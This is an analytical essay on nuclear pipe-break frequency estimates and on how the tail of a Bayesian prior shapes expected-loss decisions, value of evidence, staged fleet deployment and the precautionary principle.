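The best argument for keeping the 2004 estimate of the chance of a break is that experience can't yet test it. By 2024, the world's reactors had recorded 1,422 cracks and leaks in main cooling pipes wider than 6 inches, and none had released as much as 100 gallons a minute. By the rule of three, the average chance that a crack or leak leads to such a release is at most about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. But the average chances derived from the panel's answers for the three largest categories are much smaller, from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 330,000, and 1,422 cases provide little evidence for choosing between them. A defender could add that better inspection should catch cracks earlier, when they are less dangerous. The old estimate would then be too high for today's plants, and keeping it would be cautious.

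The main objection is that measures which prevent most precursors may leave the most dangerous ones. Suppose that 99 of every 100 cracks would leak long before the pipe could break, and the other has a 1% chance of breaking the pipe without warning. The average chance of a break is 1 in 10,000 per crack. New measures prevent 90 of the harmless cracks but do nothing about the dangerous one. Ten cracks remain, and the average chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of breaks hasn't changed, but an analyst who kept the old 1 in 10,000 would report a tenfold improvement.

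Sallaberry and colleagues mention that if a crack grows slowly through the wall, it may spread along the surface instead, and the pipe could then rupture without first leaking enough for anyone to notice. Even so, they assume that the probability derived from the 2004 answers still represents current knowledge.

The calculation may also count some of the improvement twice. Travers reports that the panel paid close attention to how far inspections, leak detection and water chemistry would limit ageing. If its members lowered their estimates of break frequency because they expected these measures to work, the chance derived from their answers already includes part of the benefit. Multiplying it by a precursor rate that has fallen for the same reason would count that part again.

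Scaling the estimates also leaves the panel's disagreements unresolved. For the largest break in a pressurised-water reactor, the arithmetic mean of the panel's answers was 52 times the geometric mean that Sallaberry and colleagues used, so the choice of average changes the estimate more than a tenfold change in the precursor rate would.

In SSHAC terms, the reexamination was a revision. The NRC allows a revision to cover only some parts of a model, as long as someone considers how changing one part affects the others. For the pipes, a partial revision would have meant asking experts whether a cracked pipe is as likely to break today as in 2004.

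Sallaberry and colleagues conclude that neither method gave a reason to raise the 2004 frequencies. Their evidence supports that conclusion, which was the one the NRC most needed, but it isn't strong enough to justify replacing the 2004 figures with ones ten times lower. Anyone who wants to rely on the lower figures should first elicit new expert estimates of the chance that a precursor becomes a break.

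### The triggers they share

Much the same things prompt a review under both procedures, but the reviews start differently. An earthquake review begins with a new study of the whole problem, which can show that an old argument has failed even in places nobody had thought to check. The pipe-break reexamination took the structure of the old estimate as given and recalculated parts of it.

| Trigger | Earthquake hazard | Pipe breaks |
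|---|---|---|
| New data | More earthquakes on record | Twenty more years of cracks and leaks |
| New methods | Better ways to convert between magnitude scales | The xLPR program |
| A failed assumption | A changed technical basis, even with the same hazard | Plants no longer run as the panel assumed, for example at higher power |
| A new use | A licence for a new facility | More highly enriched fuel |
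| Time | Ten years at Department of Energy sites | Ten years, or five for new types of failure |

The faults under a site are much the same after ten years, so when an earthquake assessment is reviewed, usually only people's knowledge has changed. For pipe failures, an analyst also has to check which old data still describe the plants, because the plants have changed too. New data alone may need only an ordinary update, but if an assumption has failed, the judgments that depended on it need to be elicited again.

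A fixed review date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but it only works if someone keeps to it. Under the commissioners' schedule, new pipe-break estimates were due around 2014, about a decade before the new fuel prompted this reexamination.

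## How should a prior-dependent estimate enter a decision?

The NRC wanted to know how often pipes break because it had to decide which breaks a plant must be able to withstand. Such decisions compare expected losses, which can depend on the part of a prior with the least evidence behind it.

### How the tail sets the mean

If each failure costs L and the costs simply add up, the expected loss over N demands is

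N × L × (mean of p)

The median of p doesn't appear. Suppose two teams of engineers both choose a lognormal prior with a median of 10⁻⁵. One team's prior is narrow, with a 95th percentile 3 times the median, and the other's is wide, with a 95th percentile 30 times the median. If σ is the standard deviation of ln p, then

95th percentile/median = e^(1.645σ)

mean/median = e^(σ²/2)

The narrow prior has a σ of 0.67 and a mean of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The wide prior has a σ of 2.07 and a mean of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, so its expected loss is almost seven times as high. About two-thirds of the wide prior's mean comes from the top 5% of its probability, compared with 16% for the narrow prior.

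The difference can decide a licence application. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to a plant's licence, tells applicants to compare means with its limits. The NRC will consider an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. If an increase has a median of 0.5 in a million, the narrow spread gives a mean of about 0.6 in a million, below that limit, and the wide spread gives about 4 in a million, above it.

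Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example in which the tail of the prior represents flawed safety cases. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight and the other 10% have a 10⁻² chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight. Strigini suggests adding a backup claim, such as evidence that the chance is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main argument is wrong. That would cut the risk to about 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ if the backup claim had a 1% chance of being wrong. A modest claim about the bad case can therefore reduce the risk more than a stronger claim about the good case, at least until a long accident-free record has made the bad case unlikely.

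### One unknown shared by a fleet

Suppose an operator has 1,000 identical units and each will face 100 demands. The units share a design, so they share the same unknown p. The chance of at least one failure in N demands is

1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

where E is the average over the prior. For the fleet's 100,000 demands, the two priors give these results:

| | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1.25 | 8.5 |
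| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 59% |
| Chance of 30 or more failures | below 1 in a million | about 5% |

The wide prior gives a slightly lower chance of any failure, but far more failures on average. If the operator knew that p was exactly 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, at least one failure would be almost certain, and the chance of 30 or more would be below 1 in 100 million. Uncertainty about a shared p makes failures cluster, so the fleet will probably have few failures but could have very many.

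Which prior looks worse depends on what the decision-maker fears. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that a maker launching a new model may fear any accident at all, while someone who pays compensation cares how many there are. Bunching doesn't change the expected loss if each failure adds a fixed amount, but often the losses aren't additive. If 30 failures would bankrupt the operator and do a further £200 million of damage, that possibility adds about £10 million to the expected loss under the wide prior and practically nothing under the narrow one.

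Shared uncertainty also weakens backups. If two valves must both fail, and fail independently for any given p, the chance of losing both is the mean of p², which is larger than the square of the mean. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, show that for n components with a lognormal prior the ratio is

e^(n(n−1)σ²/2)

For two valves this is 1.6 with the narrow prior and about 70 with the wide one. The two valves are likely to be bad together if the analyst has misjudged the design, even without a flood or faulty maintenance procedure.

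The shape of the prior's tail matters too. If a lognormal prior's 95th percentile is 10 times its median, the ratio for three valves is about 360. A gamma prior with the same mean and variance gives about 94.

### Finding the prior that changes the decision

Suppose each failure in the fleet costs £1 million, and the operator can spend £5 million on a backup that prevents them all. The backup is worth buying if the mean of p is above 5 × 10⁻⁵. The operator should buy it under the wide prior but not under the narrow one.

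To find where the decision flips, we set the mean to five times the median:

σ = √(2 ln 5) ≈ 1.79

e^(1.645 × 1.79) ≈ 19

The 95th percentile is then 19 times the median, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineers accept the median and the lognormal shape, they only have to judge whether the chance that p exceeds this value is more or less than 5%.

A useful report would give the results for the range of priors that people defend, the prior at which the decision changes, and the evidence for a prior on either side of that point. Using a deliberately pessimistic bound is no substitute, because in the newborn screening example it made a serious illness look less likely.

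In its guidance on uncertainty, the NRC similarly asks whether a doubtful assumption could change the estimated risk enough to alter the decision. Regulatory Guide 1.174 tells applicants to look for alternative assumptions that would bring the result closer to being unacceptable. It limits the search to reasonable alternatives, defined as those that are broadly accepted and at least as well founded as the assumption they would replace. This limit keeps the work manageable, but it could exclude a minority view like that of the pipe-break panelist whose theory dominated the arithmetic mean.

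Sometimes no plausible prior changes the answer. In *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, Everett and Dezfuli (2016) asked whether the rocket could soon meet NASA's limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a crew during ascent. They assumed that the escape system would work 85% of the time, which meant the rocket had to be 99.3% reliable. After 18 successes and then a failure, they estimated its reliability on the next flight at 93.8%, with only a 6% chance of reaching 99.3% by the 40th flight. Even with no more failures, the estimate would not have reached 99.3% until flight 129. The conclusion held when they varied their priors for the rocket's initial reliability and its rate of improvement. But every run used the same formula for how rockets improve, so they did not test whether the conclusion depended on that formula.

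### What more evidence is worth

If the decision does depend on the prior, the operator can pay for more evidence before choosing. The value of that evidence is the expected cost of the best choice now minus the expected cost of the best choice after seeing the results, averaged over the possible results.

With the wide prior, the operator's best choice now is to buy the backup for £5 million. An operator who could learn p exactly would buy it only if p were above 5 × 10⁻⁵, which has a 22% chance of being true, and the average cost would fall to £1.9 million. Knowing p is therefore worth £3.1 million, and no test or expert panel can be worth more. With the narrow prior, knowing p is worth only about £11,000, because p is very unlikely to be high enough to justify the backup.

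The table shows what simulated demands are worth under the wide prior. The operator skips the backup if the test produces no failures and buys it otherwise.

| Test | Chance of no failure | Mean of p after a clean test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demands | 95% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | £0.8 million |
| 10,000 demands | 77% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | £2.6 million |

At £100 per simulated demand, the longer test costs £1 million and is still the better buy. It is worth so much because the high values of p, which contribute most to the mean, are the ones that testing rules out fastest.

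The same calculation applies to a new elicitation. Suppose the operator thinks a panel of experts is equally likely to settle on the narrow prior or the wide one. The means of the two priors average 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, so without a panel the operator would narrowly decide against buying the backup. If the panel settled on the wide prior, buying the backup would save £3.5 million. Since the operator gives that a 50% chance, the panel is worth about £1.7 million, provided its members know something that distinguishes the two cases.

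The value of a test also depends on the prior. An overconfident analyst who uses the narrow prior will conclude that testing is hardly worth paying for, and so will never discover the mistake. It is safer to calculate the value with the widest prior that anyone involved can defend.

### Letting exposure grow with the record

Real operation also tests the system, and an operator can limit the losses by starting with a few units. All units share the same p, which makes a large fleet risky but also means that a failure in one pilot unit is evidence about the rest.

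Bishop and colleagues work out how fast a fleet may grow, using the example of self-driving vehicles. They start from Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case method, which needs only the probability that the system has no relevant faults. After a given amount of accident-free operation, the method gives a "confidence horizon": how much further the fleet can operate with, for example, a 95% chance of no accident. The horizon is a multiple, k, of the accident-free operation so far.

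| Prior probability of no faults | Horizon in demands, as a multiple of the record (k) | Horizon in calendar time if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the calendar multiple is only √(k + 1) − 1. In the bottom row, nearly all of the 95% comes from the prior.

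In one of their examples, five vehicles at a restricted site such as a mine run for two years without an accident. With k at 5, the same five could run for another ten years. If the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, that ten-year horizon drops to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon is about 15 months.

The 95% applies to each horizon separately, and an operator who keeps extending the fleet accepts a new risk each time. If the probability of no faults is 92%, the chance of ever having an accident could be as high as 8%. Staging mainly limits how many vehicles are on the road when a fault becomes apparent.

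Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, describes the certification of aircraft software in the same way, and credits the idea to Strigini and Povyakalo. A new airliner enters service in small numbers, so flight tests only have to support confidence in the first six months or so. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with more aircraft, unless a problem grounds the fleet.

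The calculation assumes that past and future demands share the same p, so a change partway through invalidates it. Suppose the assessor started with a 92% probability of no faults, and a software update has a 5% chance of adding one. The probability of no faults could then be as low as 87%, which reduces k from 5 to about 1.8. If the assessor can't justify carrying over the old record, the clean record that k multiplies also restarts from zero.

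Bishop and colleagues suggest keeping the old record if the maker can show convincingly that the change did not reduce safety, and say that any error would then be pessimistic. This is true when the change is made, but Littlewood and colleagues showed that reusing the old distribution can become optimistic once the new version has its own failure-free record.

A single accident removes all confidence under the worst-case prior, so the method suits a small early fleet but not a large one that will have occasional accidents. A small pilot may also miss conditions that the full fleet will encounter, because one test vehicle can't sample every region.

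### When one failure would be ruinous

Staged operation requires that someone can survive the first failure and learn from it. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that if an action could cause severe harm to health or the environment everywhere, nobody should take it until those proposing it have shown with near-certainty that it is safe. They treat these cases as problems of ruin, in which the whole system could fail. They include genetically modified organisms in this group, but regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood.

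The argument for their rule is strongest when people will face the danger repeatedly. If each exposure carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is 37%, and no later gain can make up for ruin. The expected loss also depends on the tail of the prior, which is hardest to defend when nothing similar has ever happened. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who say that if most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is.

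Defenders of expected loss can reply that nobody can apply "near-certainty" without first giving it a number. A failure-free record can't supply certainty, so a strict reading would forbid almost any new technology that could conceivably cause global harm. Refusing can be dangerous too, for example if the technology would have prevented another disaster. Expected loss can also account for ruin by assigning it a very large loss. If an action would bring £10 million in benefits and ruin counts as a loss of £10 trillion, the action is acceptable only if the mean probability of ruin is below 1 in a million.

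*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* shows how precaution can follow from an expected-loss calculation. The calculation gives some weight to outcomes nobody has listed. The decision-maker chooses the safe option if that weight, multiplied by the safe option's advantage in those outcomes, exceeds the risky option's advantage in the listed ones. If unlisted outcomes have a weight of 1% and the safe option would be better by 100 units in them, the risky option has to be better by more than one unit in the listed outcomes. Someone still has to choose the weight and estimate the safe option's advantage in the unlisted outcomes.

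Expected loss is the better guide for a reactor protection system or a fleet of vehicles, where losses are limited and people can learn from early failures, as long as the analyst reports the point at which the decision would change. For a danger that no pilot study could safely reveal, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. Even then, the regulator should say in advance what probability of ruin would be low enough, because otherwise neither side can know what evidence would be enough.
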